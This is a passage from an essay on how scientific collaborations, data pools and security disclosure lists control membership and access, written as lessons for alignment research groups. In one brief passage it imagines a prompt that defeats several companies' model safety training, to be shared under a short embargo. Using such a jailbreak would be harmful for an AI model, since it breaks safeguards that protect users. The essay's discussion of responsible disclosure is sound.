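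Wrongful rejections are harder to count. In 117 cases the maintainers' only stated reason was that the work looked AI-generated, and in 439 they gave no reason. Authors protested in just 4% of cases, but some honest newcomers may have left without complaining, as many did on Wikipedia.

Godot's rule seems best suited to alignment groups, because newcomers can still show what they can do by fixing bugs and writing documentation. It should deter careless people who want quick credit for a large feature, but it would be less effective against a patient attacker, since Jia Tan also began with small, harmless contributions. AI tools could now help an attacker build such a record in many projects at once, so newcomers who make a few good contributions should be allowed to attempt larger tasks but not to approve their own work.

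## How scientific collaborations and shared data pools control entry

Unlike open-source developers, scientists who pool their data often have to control who may read and use it, because the data may describe patients or because the people who spent years collecting it want to publish first.

### The Bermuda Principles and later genome projects

Before the public project to sequence the human genome, biologists had hardly discussed sharing data. David Haussler, a genome scientist, recalls in the UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research* that successful investigators normally kept their data to themselves for as long as they could. This habit could have ruined a project shared among laboratories in several countries. In February 1996, representatives of the main sequencing centres from five nations met in Bermuda and agreed to put human DNA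 sequence in public databases, ideally within 24 hours. These Bermuda Principles became formal policy by early 1998.

The idea came from John Sulston, Robert Waterston and other biologists who studied a small worm. Daily sharing let worm laboratories check each other's sequence and avoid doing the same work twice. It did the same for the human project, and also made the human sequence harder to patent.

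Anyone could read and use the Human Genome Project's sequence anonymously, but only the funded centres could contribute to it, and their leaders and funders set the rules. Because the data came without conditions, the rival company Celera could combine the public sequence with its own and still restrict use of the data it sold. Williams's study suggests that those restrictions held back later research.

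Later projects kept the principle of rapid release but added conditions. The legal scholar Jorge Contreras (2010), in *Bermuda's Legacy*, identifies five aims behind the rules: coordinating the project, advancing science, avoiding patents and other legal obstacles, protecting the people whose data a project uses, and letting those who produced the data publish first. The Bermuda Principles did nothing for privacy and little for publication priority, which mattered more as projects began to study patients and to produce data that could make a scientist's career. H3Africa (2018), a genomics programme for African researchers, summarised the changes in a presentation:

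| Period | Kind of data | New condition |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2000s | Large whole-genome assemblies | Users should wait for the producers' first paper before publishing whole-genome analyses |
| Mid-2000s | Genomes of people whose traits or illnesses researchers had recorded | Only controlled-access databases receive the data |
| Mid-2000s | Data on what parts of the genome do | A voluntary moratorium lets the producers publish first |

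Some projects also attached legal terms. Users of HapMap, a map of common human genetic variation, originally had to click to accept a licence. According to KEI (2025), the licence was meant to prevent "parasitic patents", in which someone takes free data, adds a little and then claims rights that block everyone else.

A 2007 policy covered studies that scan many people's genomes for variants linked to disease. It still required quick data release, but other scientists could not publish or present results from the data for up to 12 months, according to WashU's *Science article has implications for all rapidly developing fields*, which describes Contreras's work. Joly and Knoppers (2012) found that many genomics institutes had qualified their commitment to openness with publication moratoria and similar policies.

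A moratorium on publishing harms science less than a delay in releasing data. Under a one-year moratorium, outsiders can look for mistakes and start follow-up experiments as soon as the laboratory releases its data, and they lose only the chance to publish first. If the laboratory held the data back instead, they would have to wait a year to do either. An alignment group that worries about credit could share drafts on the same terms. This wouldn't keep a dangerous method secret, since every reader would have it from the first day. It also depends on people keeping their word, although a controlled-access database can cut off those who don't.

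### Small consortia inside the Rare Diseases network

No single hospital sees enough patients with a very rare disease to learn much about it. In 2003 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up the Rare Diseases Clinical Research Network to fund groups of hospitals and universities that would study such diseases together. The National Urea Cycle Disorders Foundation's *Urea Cycle Disorders Consortium* describes one of the 11 consortia that won the initial awards. The consortium studies inherited disorders in which the body can't clear ammonia properly, and the foundation, which represents patients, helped set it up. It started with five academic centres. By December 2021 it had 16 in the United States, Canada and Europe, with 38 faculty investigators, according to the network's *Consortium Spotlight* (2021).

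In *The Rare Disease Clinical Research Network as a Nested Commons*, Strandburg, Frischmann and Cui (2014) treat each consortium in the network as a small commons inside a larger one. NIH decides which consortia belong and funds them for a few years at a time. Each consortium's investigators run its studies, while the network supplies common services such as a data centre. Anyone can read the published results, but the network restricts access to personal information. For example, when patients join a contact registry to hear about studies, the Urea Cycle Disorders Consortium tells them that their details go to the network's data centre, not directly to the consortium's researchers.

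Nesting keeps the groups whose members have to trust one another small. Eleven consortia of five centres contain a total of 110 pairs of centres that must work closely together, whereas a single group of 55 centres would contain 1,485. The common data centre also saves each consortium the expense of building its own.

The drawback is that members depend on whoever runs the outer layer. The Urea Cycle Disorders Consortium reached its fourth round of funding, but its *Website Policies* page now calls it a "previously funded" member of the network. Fixed terms stop an established group from keeping its place indefinitely, but they are poorly suited to long studies of patients and give the funder a great deal of power over what the members study.

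The consortium's growth is encouraging, but nesting may not be the cause, since steady public money could have had the same effect. Strandburg and colleagues offer their observations as hypotheses to test against other consortia. An alignment version might have several small confidential groups that share a vetting office, a computing cluster and an appeals panel. Sharing would save each group a lot of work, but a company that gained control of the vetting office would have influence over all of them.

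### LIGO and its secret tests

The LIGO Scientific Collaboration restricts entry mainly to get reliable results. It analyses data from detectors that look for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space produced by events such as black hole collisions. The signals are so faint that ordinary vibrations can imitate them, and the field has had false alarms. From 1969, the physicist Joseph Weber repeatedly announced detections that nobody else could reproduce.

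LIGO admits research groups, which then bring in their own scientists. Under an earlier version of the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's bylaws, a group that wants to join agrees with the elected spokesperson on what it will contribute and writes this into a draft agreement. It then presents the plan to the members, and a council votes on it. A group stays until it withdraws or the collaboration expels it. The collaboration is large even though it controls entry. Wikipedia's article *LIGO Scientific Collaboration* puts its membership at 1,659 scientists.

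Access to new data is the reward for this work. Under a 2024 draft for a merged international network, IGWN, full member groups would all meet the same expectations in return for early access to data. Groups that wanted a looser connection could become affiliates and pay less into the common funds, but they would get neither the private data nor authorship of papers based on it.

LIGO reviews papers internally before they reach a journal, and it has tested its members by planting false signals. In September 2010, a few people with permission to deceive their colleagues moved the detectors' mirrors to imitate the effect of two massive objects colliding. The analysts noticed the signal, studied it for about six months and drafted a paper announcing a discovery before the leaders told them in March 2011 that it was fake.

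The test checked the software and also showed that the members could find a signal, agree on what it was and write it up without knowing whether it was real. It had to be kept secret, because it would have failed if the analysts had known about it, and running it in an open collaboration might have misled the whole field for half a year. But one success is weak evidence of how often the analysts would miss a signal, and the exercise took up a lot of people's time. An alignment group could do something similar by planting a known flaw in a model and seeing whether the group's reviewers approve a paper that overlooks it.

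When a real signal arrived on 14 September 2015, LIGO's leaders had to make sure that nobody had planted it. LIGO kept the details private until it announced the discovery on 11 February 2016, but within two weeks of the detection, Lawrence Krauss, a physicist outside the collaboration, was repeating a rumour about it on Twitter. The leak only spoiled a surprise, but a similar rumour about a dangerous AI method would have been an idea hazard, which can cause harm even without the details.

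LIGO also keeps its data secret only for a limited time. It publishes the data around a discovery with the paper, and the rest after about 18 months. Since 2019 it has sent automatic public alerts, usually within minutes, so that astronomers can point telescopes at the source. The fixed release date gives outsiders a chance to improve on LIGO's internal review. Researchers at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton searched the public data with their own methods and reported black-hole collisions that LIGO's own reviewers had not found.

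### Controlled access to human genetic data

A person's DNA can identify them and reveal things about their relatives, and they can't change it after a leak. NIH therefore keeps individual records in controlled-access repositories, such as the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP). A researcher applies by describing a project, and their institution must support the application. An NIH committee then checks whether the project fits what participants agreed to when they gave their data. Approved users promise not to try to identify anyone or pass the data on. Anyone can see what studies the database holds, but permission to use individual records covers only the approved project.

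NIH has had to adjust the boundary as it learned more about the risk. In 2008 geneticists showed that someone who already had a person's DNA could sometimes tell from a study's summary figures whether that person had taken part. NIH quickly moved such summaries behind controlled access. In 2018, after reconsidering the risks and benefits, it made most of them public again. That reversal took a long time, but it illustrates the purpose of Navaie's review dates.

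More recent changes have dealt with computer security and foreign governments. In December 2024, COGR (2024), an association of research universities, summarised new requirements for researchers who use the genetic data and for people who build the tools and platforms that handle it. Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025) reports that the security standard has 110 complex controls and that the university had to pause its own access in October 2025 until its systems complied.

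NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) went further by barring institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access repositories, starting on 4 April 2025. The notice cites an executive order and a regulation meant to stop these countries from obtaining sensitive data about Americans. An NIH spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that the agency was also ending projects already under way (*NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*). One of the affected databases contains cancer statistics that scientists in China used heavily. Experts quoted in Yicai's *US Access Ban to Biomedical Data to Hinder Innovative Int'l Cooperation Projects* expected the ban to damage important international projects, although they spoke only days after it began.

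The restrictions have since become more firmly established, and the ban now looks lasting. In September 2025 NIH (2025) issued common security and operating standards for the repositories, and a companion policy from NIH (2025) covered physical samples such as blood and tissue. In December NIH (2025) proposed a revision of its main policy on sharing genomic data that would bring these directives together, including the ban. According to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, repositories must now review each request, confirm the requester's identity, maintain adequate security and restrict sharing with institutions in the listed countries.

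The country rule is easy to apply, but it is a crude test of trustworthiness. It excludes a cancer researcher in Tehran however careful their plan is, and it does not screen out careless researchers in Ohio. The rule may still make sense if the concern is that a government could force its institutions to hand over data, since checking individual applicants would not reveal that risk. It is unknown whether the ban has prevented any misuse, but the cancelled projects are a definite loss. The security controls address a wider range of threats, including theft from American universities, but rich universities can meet them more easily than poor ones.

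### What GISAID achieved

The Global Initiative on Sharing All Influenza Data (GISAID) started from a different problem. People with valuable data didn't want to share it. According to GISAID's account of its origins, many scientists held back influenza sequences because they feared that others would publish first or fail to acknowledge them. Some governments, particularly in poorer countries, worried that companies would use the sequences to make vaccines that those countries' own people couldn't get. Public archives such as GenBank offered no protection, since anyone could download from them anonymously.

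GISAID's database opened in 2008. Anyone may apply for a free login, whatever their scientific credentials, but they must identify themselves and accept terms of use. Contributors keep their rights in the data, and users may not redistribute it. GISAID releases sequences to all users as soon as its staff have checked them, and contributors can't delay release until they publish a paper.

This persuaded wary countries to take part. The UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *Scientists call for fully open sharing of coronavirus genome data* gives the example of March 2013, when China posted sequences of the H7N9 bird flu virus on the same day it told the World Health Organization (WHO) about three human infections. During the COVID-19 pandemic, GISAID became the main source of coronavirus sequences. By November 2026, it had received almost 22.7 million submissions across its five databases.

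GISAID (2026) also states that the average nation shares 90% of its coronavirus sequences only through GISAID. This average appears to count a country with a few hundred sequences as much as one with millions, so it doesn't mean that 90% of all sequences are unavailable elsewhere. But it does show that many countries prefer GISAID's terms to those of the open archives. Requiring a login probably brought in more data than it kept from users, although nobody can say what those countries would have done without GISAID.

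### Complaints about GISAID's control

The same login gives GISAID power over the people who depend on it. A dozen scientists interviewed for Science's *Coronavirus sequence trove sparks frustration* in 2021 complained of an opaque access process, unexplained interruptions, and angry calls or legal threats after disputes over resharing. Another version of the article, Wadman (2021), *Critics decry access, transparency issues with key trove of coronavirus sequences*, describes how software developer Angie Hinrichs had difficulties when she asked for an automatic data feed to display mutations on a widely used genome browser.

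A more public dispute followed in March 2023, after an international group downloaded and analysed Chinese data from the Wuhan market linked to early COVID-19 cases. Scientists affiliated with China's Centre for Disease Control, who had produced the data, complained. On 21 March, GISAID emailed the group to say that it was suspending their logins while it investigated, and that it had asked for comments on 13 March (GISAID, 2023). The Hindu reports that GISAID restored access the next day, after the group supplied evidence that it had tried to collaborate with the Chinese team. According to Kopp and Corin of the campaign organisation US Right to Know, GISAID called the suspension a "last resort" and said the group had ignored its requests.

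GISAID had a legitimate reason to take the complaint seriously, because contributors might stop sharing data if it never enforced its terms. But the data was relevant to how the pandemic began, and the Chinese scientists had an interest in who analysed it first. A body that has to keep contributors happy isn't well placed to judge such a case alone.

GISAID's formal governance offered little reassurance. The board of the association behind it consisted of its founder, Peter Bogner, and two German lawyers who took no part in daily operations. GISAID's scientific advisers rarely met, according to Awesome Capital's *Control issues* (2023), a repost of an article from *Science*. Arguments over control began soon after GISAID launched. Scientific American's *Open-Access Flu Research Web Site Is Relaunched Amid Controversy* describes a legal dispute between the organisations that created the database.

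The latest conflict concerns data feeds, which GISAID grants under separate agreements to people who run public tracking tools. GISAID's *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) gives its reasons for ending four of these feeds. GISAID also published redacted letters to the people involved, who kept their ordinary logins.

| Who lost the feed | GISAID's reason |
|---|---|
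| An evolutionary biologist | Shared the data and login details with people who hadn't accepted the terms |
| The developers of Outbreak.info, a site that tracked variants | Repeatedly left the site out of date, once for 37 days, while still downloading data |
| The developer of another variant dashboard | Let anonymous users download details of more than 17 million viruses |
| The developer of Nextstrain, which maps how viruses evolve | Few people were downloading the data packages made from the feed |

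The accusation about anonymous downloads is serious if true, because such downloads would break the promise that brought many contributors to GISAID. In the Nextstrain case, even GISAID's own account describes no breach of the terms. In an email of 1 October 2025, the secretariat said that 79 users had downloaded the packages 88 times in seven months, or about three times a week, and that its resources were limited (GISAID, *data packages made available for download*, 2026). Yet GISAID's website later presented all four cases as examples of feeds withdrawn for "non-compliance".

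Bedford and Neher (2025), in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses*, reply that the packages were a by-product and that the feed's original purpose was to update Nextstrain's public family tree of the virus, which still had many daily visitors. GISAID offered to run the software itself and send them the results. Bedford and Neher thought this unworkable because they change their methods continuously, and they also wanted to keep their analyses clearly separate from other people's. GISAID says the developer at first accepted a version of the offer and then never followed up.

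GISAID also said it gives access only to "natural persons, not groups", in a reply printed in Nextstrain's *Fact check & on-the-record comment re* (2025). This rule makes it easier to hold someone responsible for a leak, but it also means a public service used around the world can depend on one person's agreement with the secretariat.

Bedford and Neher (2026) reported in February, in *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds*, that the feed was still off and that they expected it to stay off. They and members of three other projects had published a response to GISAID. Nextstrain continues to analyse sequences from the open archives, but those archives cover some parts of the world poorly because many countries submit mainly to GISAID.

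Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* argues that a similar interruption early in a new pandemic would be devastating, and recommends a database under WHO. It concedes that the open archives have almost no governance and that governments can interfere with databases they run. It also describes Pathoplexus, a newer and still small database run by scientists, as promising. In November 2026 countries were still negotiating the WHO agreement's rules on sharing viruses and the benefits from them. GISAID told the negotiators that its registration process protects contributors' rights and keeps out falsified data.

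### Matching the rule to its purpose

| | Read | Contribute | Govern | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | Anyone | Funded sequencing centres | Centres and their funders | Anyone, without conditions |
| Rare Diseases network | Anyone, for published results | Centres in funded consortia | NIH selects consortia, and investigators run them | The network's data centre holds patients' contact details |
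| LIGO | Members first, the public later | Groups that the council admits | A council of member groups | Members first, the public after about 18 months |
| NIH genetic data | Anyone, for descriptions of studies | Researchers who study human participants | NIH | Approved researchers, for an approved project |
| GISAID | Registered individuals | Registered individuals | A small board and a secretariat | Registered individuals, with separate agreements for data feeds |

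GISAID's login and the genome projects' moratoria protect researchers' credit for their data. They work because most scientists care about their reputations and will follow reasonable terms, but they are a poor defence against anyone who wants to do harm. Khare, Gurry and colleagues count more than 42,000 participating researchers in *GISAID's Role in Pandemic Response*. Even if each person had only a 4 in a million chance of leaking a secret each year, the lowest of Grimes's estimates, a group that size would have about a 15% annual chance of a leak. An alignment forum that required a login and banned redistribution would make it easier to trace and credit ideas, but it shouldn't treat dangerous methods as safe to share there.

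Privacy depends on what users do with the data, so NIH's review of each project and its ban on identifying participants are more relevant than a scientist's publication record. The country ban serves national security and does little to protect privacy within the United States. LIGO's restrictions protect the quality of results, and partly also members' credit, since members get the first chance at discoveries. These restrictions rely on planned tests and eventual publication.

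Confirming a user's identity helps with credit, privacy and security, and strong computer security helps with both privacy and secrecy. But an identity check doesn't show whether a contributor's data is sound, and GISAID's claim that registration keeps out false data is only partly convincing. Registration makes a forger easier to trace if the forger registered under a real name. Curators who examine the sequences are a better safeguard against false data.

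A collective should therefore state what each restriction is for, so that members can tell when someone is using it for something else. If GISAID's agreement with Nextstrain had stated that the feed was for updating the public tree, a low number of package downloads would have been a weak reason to end the feed. Someone independent should apply the stated purpose, and members should get notice before a service stops and a chance to appeal, unless waiting would let a leak continue.

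## How groups holding embargoed or dangerous findings choose members

When Andres Freund found the backdoor in xz Utils, he warned Debian and a private mailing list before he told the public. The list is for makers of Linux distributions, which are complete operating systems that combine Linux with thousands of other programs. Distributions share so much code that a single flaw can expose all their users, so the list gives their makers a few days to prepare fixes before attackers hear of the problem.

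### Who may join linux-distros

The linux-distros list has 20 members, including Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat, Amazon and Microsoft. A companion list called distros adds four makers of other operating systems. Openwall, a security project, sets out the rules for both in *Operating system distribution security contact lists*. Its founder, known online as Solar Designer, administers the lists. OpenSSF, an industry body for open-source security, began sponsoring their operation in 2023 (OpenSSF, 2023).

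An earlier list, vendor-sec, had also admitted individual volunteers and some software projects. When it closed in 2011, the new lists admitted only distributions. Solar Designer (2017), in *independent volunteers on distros list*, explains that this made the limit on membership clearer and avoided a slippery slope.

Since June 2017 a distribution has had to meet nine criteria:

1. It is an actively maintained Unix-like system (the family that includes Linux) with substantial open-source components.
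2. People outside its own organisation use it.
3. It has a public record, at least a year long, of releasing security fixes within 10 days of a flaw becoming public.
4. It does more than rebuild another distribution.
5. It takes part in the public security community, especially a public mailing list called oss-security.
6. It accepts the private lists' policy.
7. It will do some of the lists' work.
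8. It can handle encrypted email.
9. Someone on the private list, or an unaffiliated person who has been active on oss-security for years, vouches for one of its representatives.

The third criterion is whether an early warning would help the applicant's users. Solar Designer had already explained to an applicant in 2014 that cutting users' exposure from 8 days to 1 is a big improvement, but cutting it from 30 to 23 is much less useful. Admitting a distribution too slow to use the warning would add to the risk of leaks for almost no benefit.

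The criteria also make it hard for a fake applicant to get in. Jia Tan gained control of xz just by contributing useful code to a project with a tired maintainer, whereas a fake distribution would need real users, a year of prompt fixes and someone respected to vouch for it. A well-funded attacker might find it easier to recruit an employee of an existing member, which no admission test would catch.

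Distributions apply to join the linux-distros list in public, on oss-security, where anyone can comment. When CloudLinux applied in 2017, Solar Designer was inclined to accept it unless someone raised well-reasoned objections, but questioned whether it was more than a rebuild. In *linux-distros list membership application*, Bobby (2017) replied that CloudLinux's staff worked hard on fixes whether or not the original developers had supplied one, and Seletskiy, its chief executive, said the chief architect of ALT Linux, another distribution, was willing to vouch for one of the company's staff. CloudLinux is now a member.

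Vouching favours people who already have contacts. In 2021, the applicant for the Pop!_OS distribution didn't know whether they had any contacts on the linux-distros list. In *Pop!_OS Membership to linux-distros list*, Solar Designer pointed out that a long-standing participant in the public list could vouch for them, and asked whether anyone was willing. This rule is better than Debian's requirement for a sponsor from inside the project, because strangers can earn a recommendation by doing good work in public.

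### What members may do with a secret

Members may use what they learn only to fix the flaw for their users or, in rare extreme cases, to protect the systems their distribution depends on. They may tell only colleagues who need to know for one of those purposes and who accept the same terms, so a large company can belong to the list without most of its staff gaining access. Members can't tell customers about the flaw or even hint at it in public.

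A member that leaks information must immediately tell both the list and the person who reported the flaw. It must then investigate, report exactly how far the information spread, and say what it will do to prevent another leak. The rules set no penalty, which probably encourages honesty, since a member that expected expulsion would have a reason to hide an accidental leak. However, members can't report leaks they never notice.

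Whoever reports a flaw to the list proposes a publication date, at most 14 days away and preferably within 7. On that date, the reporter must post enough detail on oss-security for non-members to fix the flaw, but can withhold working attack code for up to 30 more days. The short limit reduces the risk of leaks, since by the leak formula the risk over two weeks is only about a twenty-sixth of the risk over a year. It also lets outsiders soon check what members did with their early access.

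Members mostly keep to the limit. Openwall (2026) lists 139 embargoed reports from January to October 2026, with a median embargo of 6.7 days. It counts each embargo as lasting until the posting on oss-security, and by that count nine lasted longer than 15 days. In two of those nine cases, someone had published the flaw elsewhere within the limit. The longest embargo, 58 days, was for a report described as "AI slop" in the eventual public posting.

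### Disputes over admission and work

The criteria grew out of a dispute with Qlustar, a distribution for computing clusters, whose representative, Roland, asked to join the lists in January 2014. *linux-distros membership* (Roland, 2014) shows that the lists had no fully formalised process at the time. Solar Designer doubted that membership would help Qlustar's users much and asked whether anyone else was convinced, but nobody was. Qlustar redistributed 99% of its packages unchanged, and Roland hadn't known that oss-security existed.

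In April, when Amazon's application looked likely to succeed, Roland asked for clear criteria and a clear explanation of Qlustar's refusal. Solar Designer replied in *Request for linux-distros list membership* (Roland, 2014) that Amazon had many users, public support and a representative with a record of open-source work. A web search for Qlustar had found at most one comment that might be independent, and a second promising one came from the company's own internet address. Solar Designer believed Qlustar was genuine but worried that accepting distributions with no visible users would tempt someone to invent one, and proposed requiring applicants to have someone vouch for them.

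Roland accepted the decision and thanked Solar Designer for the fair reasoning. The refusal may well have been right, but applicants can't correct a weakness that nobody has explained to them. The full criteria didn't appear for another three years.

The 2017 criteria were also meant to stop members from leaving all the work to the administrator. In *accepting new members to (linux-)distros lists*, Solar Designer (2017) listed 18 tasks, such as testing fixes and chasing people about publication dates, and wanted named distributions to take responsibility for each. Two days later there were 22 tasks and nobody had volunteered. Solar Designer warned that the alternative was to shut the lists down. The following week, according to Solar Designer's reply, the volunteer distribution Gentoo offered to take on up to four tasks.

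The demand largely worked. Of the 19 tasks that now require membership, 18 have a distribution in charge, although five of those have no backup. The work is still unevenly divided, since nine of the 20 linux-distros members lead all 18. Assigning tasks also helps identify inactive members, as Solar Designer intended. A member that stops doing its job has probably stopped paying attention, and the others can ask whether it still needs access.

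### When is a secret already public?

The next conflict was about when an embargo ends. The lists normally treat a flaw as public once its fix is public, because an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix. Linux kernel developers often publish a fix without mentioning security and give it time to spread. In February 2022 a kernel maintainer told someone who didn't accept the linux-distros policy to report a flaw there anyway, expecting members not to enforce the policy. Solar Designer (2022), in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel*, says members then felt discouraged from enforcing the rule at all.

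Solar Designer offered several options, including an exception for the kernel, strict enforcement and closing the list. Solar Designer counted about 4.5 votes in the replies for relaxing the policy and one for keeping it. The list relaxed its rules, and Tarreau (2023), in *Documentation*, updated the kernel's instructions to match. The exception now covers kernel flaws that the kernel's security team is handling or has just handled, as well as less serious flaws in curl.

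The compromise kept both groups talking, but its weakness became obvious in May 2026, when the discoverer of a kernel flaw called Dirty Frag asked the list for a five-day embargo. The embargo lasted about four hours because an outsider noticed the public fix, recognised what it was for and said so. Quiet fixes can also mislead the people they are supposed to protect. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Greg KH, 2026) quotes a complaint from Yves-Alexis Perez of Debian that distributions miss some security fixes when nobody labels them.

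### Can an open community keep an embargo?

In October 2023 a team from CIQ, a company that works on the Rocky Linux distribution, applied to join. Neal Gompa, who works on several other distributions, objected that Rocky only rebuilt someone else's system. He added that Rocky's public working groups shouldn't count towards the application because open projects can't keep secrets without private controls. He thought such controls went against the community process.

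Linderud (2023), in *linux-distros list membership application*, replied that Debian, Gentoo and Arch Linux were community projects and already members. Linderud had handled several embargoes for Arch. Gentoo's written agreement lets its security team share a secret with the maintainer of an affected package. These examples answer the objection well. A project can discuss nearly everything in public and still have a few people who keep secrets for a short time, provided everyone knows about the arrangement.

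A more awkward problem was that Solar Designer, the administrator who had written the criteria, had joined the CIQ team and submitted its application. Solar Designer then assessed the application, answered the objections and announced the decision to admit the team. Solar Designer (2023), in *linux-distros list membership application*, disclosed the connection and summarised everyone's comments, and an Oracle representative already on the list supported the application. Anyone can read the whole exchange and judge whether the decision was fair, but somebody else should have made it. A collective with only one administrator needs a substitute administrator for such cases.

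### Flaws found by AI in 2026

AI tools sharply increased the lists' work. The lists received 139 reports in the first ten months of 2026, up from 67 in the same months of 2025 (Openwall, 2025). Many reports covered several flaws, and one in August covered 33. But by August the lists hadn't changed their rules in response to AI, and the median embargo stayed close to the previous year's 7.0 days.

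The Linux kernel project changed its rules for security flaws found by AI. In May 2026 Torvalds suggested that any such flaw should count as public (Tarreau, 2026, *Documentation*). Under the version of the kernel's guide released in November, fixes for these flaws go through the normal public process, while the code that triggers them goes privately to maintainers. The reason given is that several researchers keep reporting the same flaws to the security team, "often on the same day" (Pogorelec, 2026, *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*). Attackers can probably also find a flaw that several honest researchers find at once.

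Stanley (2026), who coordinates security reports for large open-source projects, describes other pressures in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. The large number of reports causes accidents that break embargoes. Developers also paste secret flaws into public AI services to get help with fixes. Publishing immediately would let more people share the work.

Stanley's colleagues replied that some AI companies promise not to train on customers' material, that new material takes about six months to reach a model, and that using AI to find flaws is still slow and expensive. The first two are reasonable answers to the worry about secrets pasted into AI tools. The third is weak if the kernel team is right about same-day discoveries.

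The longer an embargo lasts, the more likely outsiders are to find and publish the flaw before it ends. If they had a 5% chance of doing so each day, a 90-day embargo would last its full term only about 1% of the time, a 14-day embargo 49% and a 7-day embargo 70%. GNOME (2026), which makes desktop software, cut its limit from 90 days to 30 but called the kernel's policy "pretty extreme" and unkind to maintainers who might feel pressed to fix flaws urgently. The linux-distros limit was already shorter than GNOME's new one, which may be why it has needed no change.

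In May, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) named three makers of DNS software, which translates website names into network addresses, among the maintainers who seemed ready to give up embargoes for flaws found by AI. Yet in October two of them, the makers of BIND and Unbound, were still giving the lists one or two days' notice. Even a day's warning lets distributions have a fix ready when the news breaks, so very short embargoes may survive in cases where long ones can't. *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, by Red Hat's Fox (2026), argues for keeping a process based on human trust.

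### The H5N1 bird-flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories created versions of the H5N1 bird-flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted its own to *Nature*. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. A strain that spread easily between people might have caused a deadly pandemic.

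The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the details that would let someone repeat the work. The recommendation was not legally binding. The editor of *Science* wanted a way to get the missing details to responsible scientists who needed them, and the government began planning one.

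Health officials could use the details to look for the same mutations in wild and farmed birds, and laboratories could use them to test whether existing vaccines and drugs worked against the new strains. But that meant the people with a good reason to see the details were spread across laboratories and ministries around the world, including in countries where H5N1 was common.

Nobody could settle who would hold the details, who would vet applicants or which country's rules would apply. The two teams had worked with viruses from Indonesia and Vietnam, and keeping the results from scientists there would have deepened the distrust over virus sharing that GISAID was meant to ease. US export controls were another obstacle. They generally exempt research that scientists intend to publish openly, and a restricted version might lose the exemption.

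In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together flu researchers, journal representatives and officials in Geneva. They concluded that nobody could set up a controlled-access system quickly, so no one was admitted under the membership rule. They also concluded that publishing the full papers after a delay would be better than publishing parts of them.

In March the advisory board reviewed revised versions of both papers and reversed its recommendation. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's in full, and backed Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Fouchier had clarified that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air hadn't died from it, and the board had heard more about how the findings could help surveillance. Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against, later complained that the organisers had weighted the meeting towards publication. *Nature* published Kawaoka's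 paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had required Fouchier to obtain an export licence.

The reversal rested partly on new information about the virus, so it doesn't show that the original worry was foolish. The board also had no workable way to share the details selectively, which left it to choose between publishing everything and withholding the details from people who could use them. By the time anyone tried to restrict the details, the idea was already public, because Fouchier had described the work at a conference in September 2011. A collective that may need to share dangerous results should choose its vetting body and settle its legal position before it has any such results.

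### Vetted access to Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic restricts the use of a model, while the other two cases restrict knowledge of a finding. Its announcement of 9 November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, presents two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which must apply to Anthropic for access.

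The argument for vetting is that the same request can be protective or harmful depending on who makes it. A hospital's security team may need to know how an attack on its network would work, and a vaccine laboratory may need to discuss how a virus enters cells. A safeguard based only on the text of the request has to refuse some of these people or help some attackers. Checking the organisation first adds information about who is asking. As with any structured access, the company can also cut off anyone who misuses the model.

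Vetting an organisation, though, reveals little about each person who works there. It may also exclude the people who need the help most, since a lone volunteer like xz maintainer Lasse Collin might not count as a cybersecurity organisation. Alignment isn't one of the two named fields either, so a group that wanted to study the model without Fable's safeguards wouldn't obviously qualify.

The most serious objection is that Anthropic both sells the model and chooses who may use the less restricted version, so it may be tempted to favour good customers over competitors and critics. That doesn't mean it has done so. Anthropic also knows far more than any outsider about what the model can do, and it has good reason to choose carefully because it would bear much of the blame for a disaster. But rejected applicants have no public forum like oss-security, where outsiders can argue with the administrator.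 An independent panel for disputed applications would reduce suspicion while leaving routine decisions to the company.

### Expiry, public criteria and the power to act

| | linux-distros | H5N1 plan | Mythos models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can't get | Details of unpublished flaws | Methods and mutations | Use of the model with fewer safeguards |
| When the restriction ends | Within 14 days, under the rules | No agreed date | When Anthropic decides |
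| Public criteria | Nine, with reasons | None agreed | Two eligible fields |
| Who decides | An administrator, after public discussion | Never settled | Anthropic |
| What members can do | Release a fix to their users | Monitor outbreaks and test vaccines, but not remove the danger | Find and fix weaknesses, or do medical research |

The linux-distros list has the easiest problem of the three. Its secrets soon lose their value, its members can fix the flaws, and an applicant's record of quick fixes is good evidence that it will fix future flaws quickly. The H5N1 details would have stayed dangerous for years, and no group of vetted scientists could have made the world immune to the virus in two weeks. Setting a date to release the details would have made little sense, but setting a date to review the decision to withhold them would have been reasonable.

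Alignment research produces both kinds of finding. If a researcher discovers a prompt that defeats the safety training of several companies' models, those companies could form a list much like linux-distros, with a short embargo and admission only for developers that fix such problems quickly. A training method that makes any model far more capable is closer to the H5N1 papers, because members would have nothing to fix. The group would have to admit only people who could do something useful with the method, such as test it or prepare defences.

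## The Alignment Forum and other alignment venues

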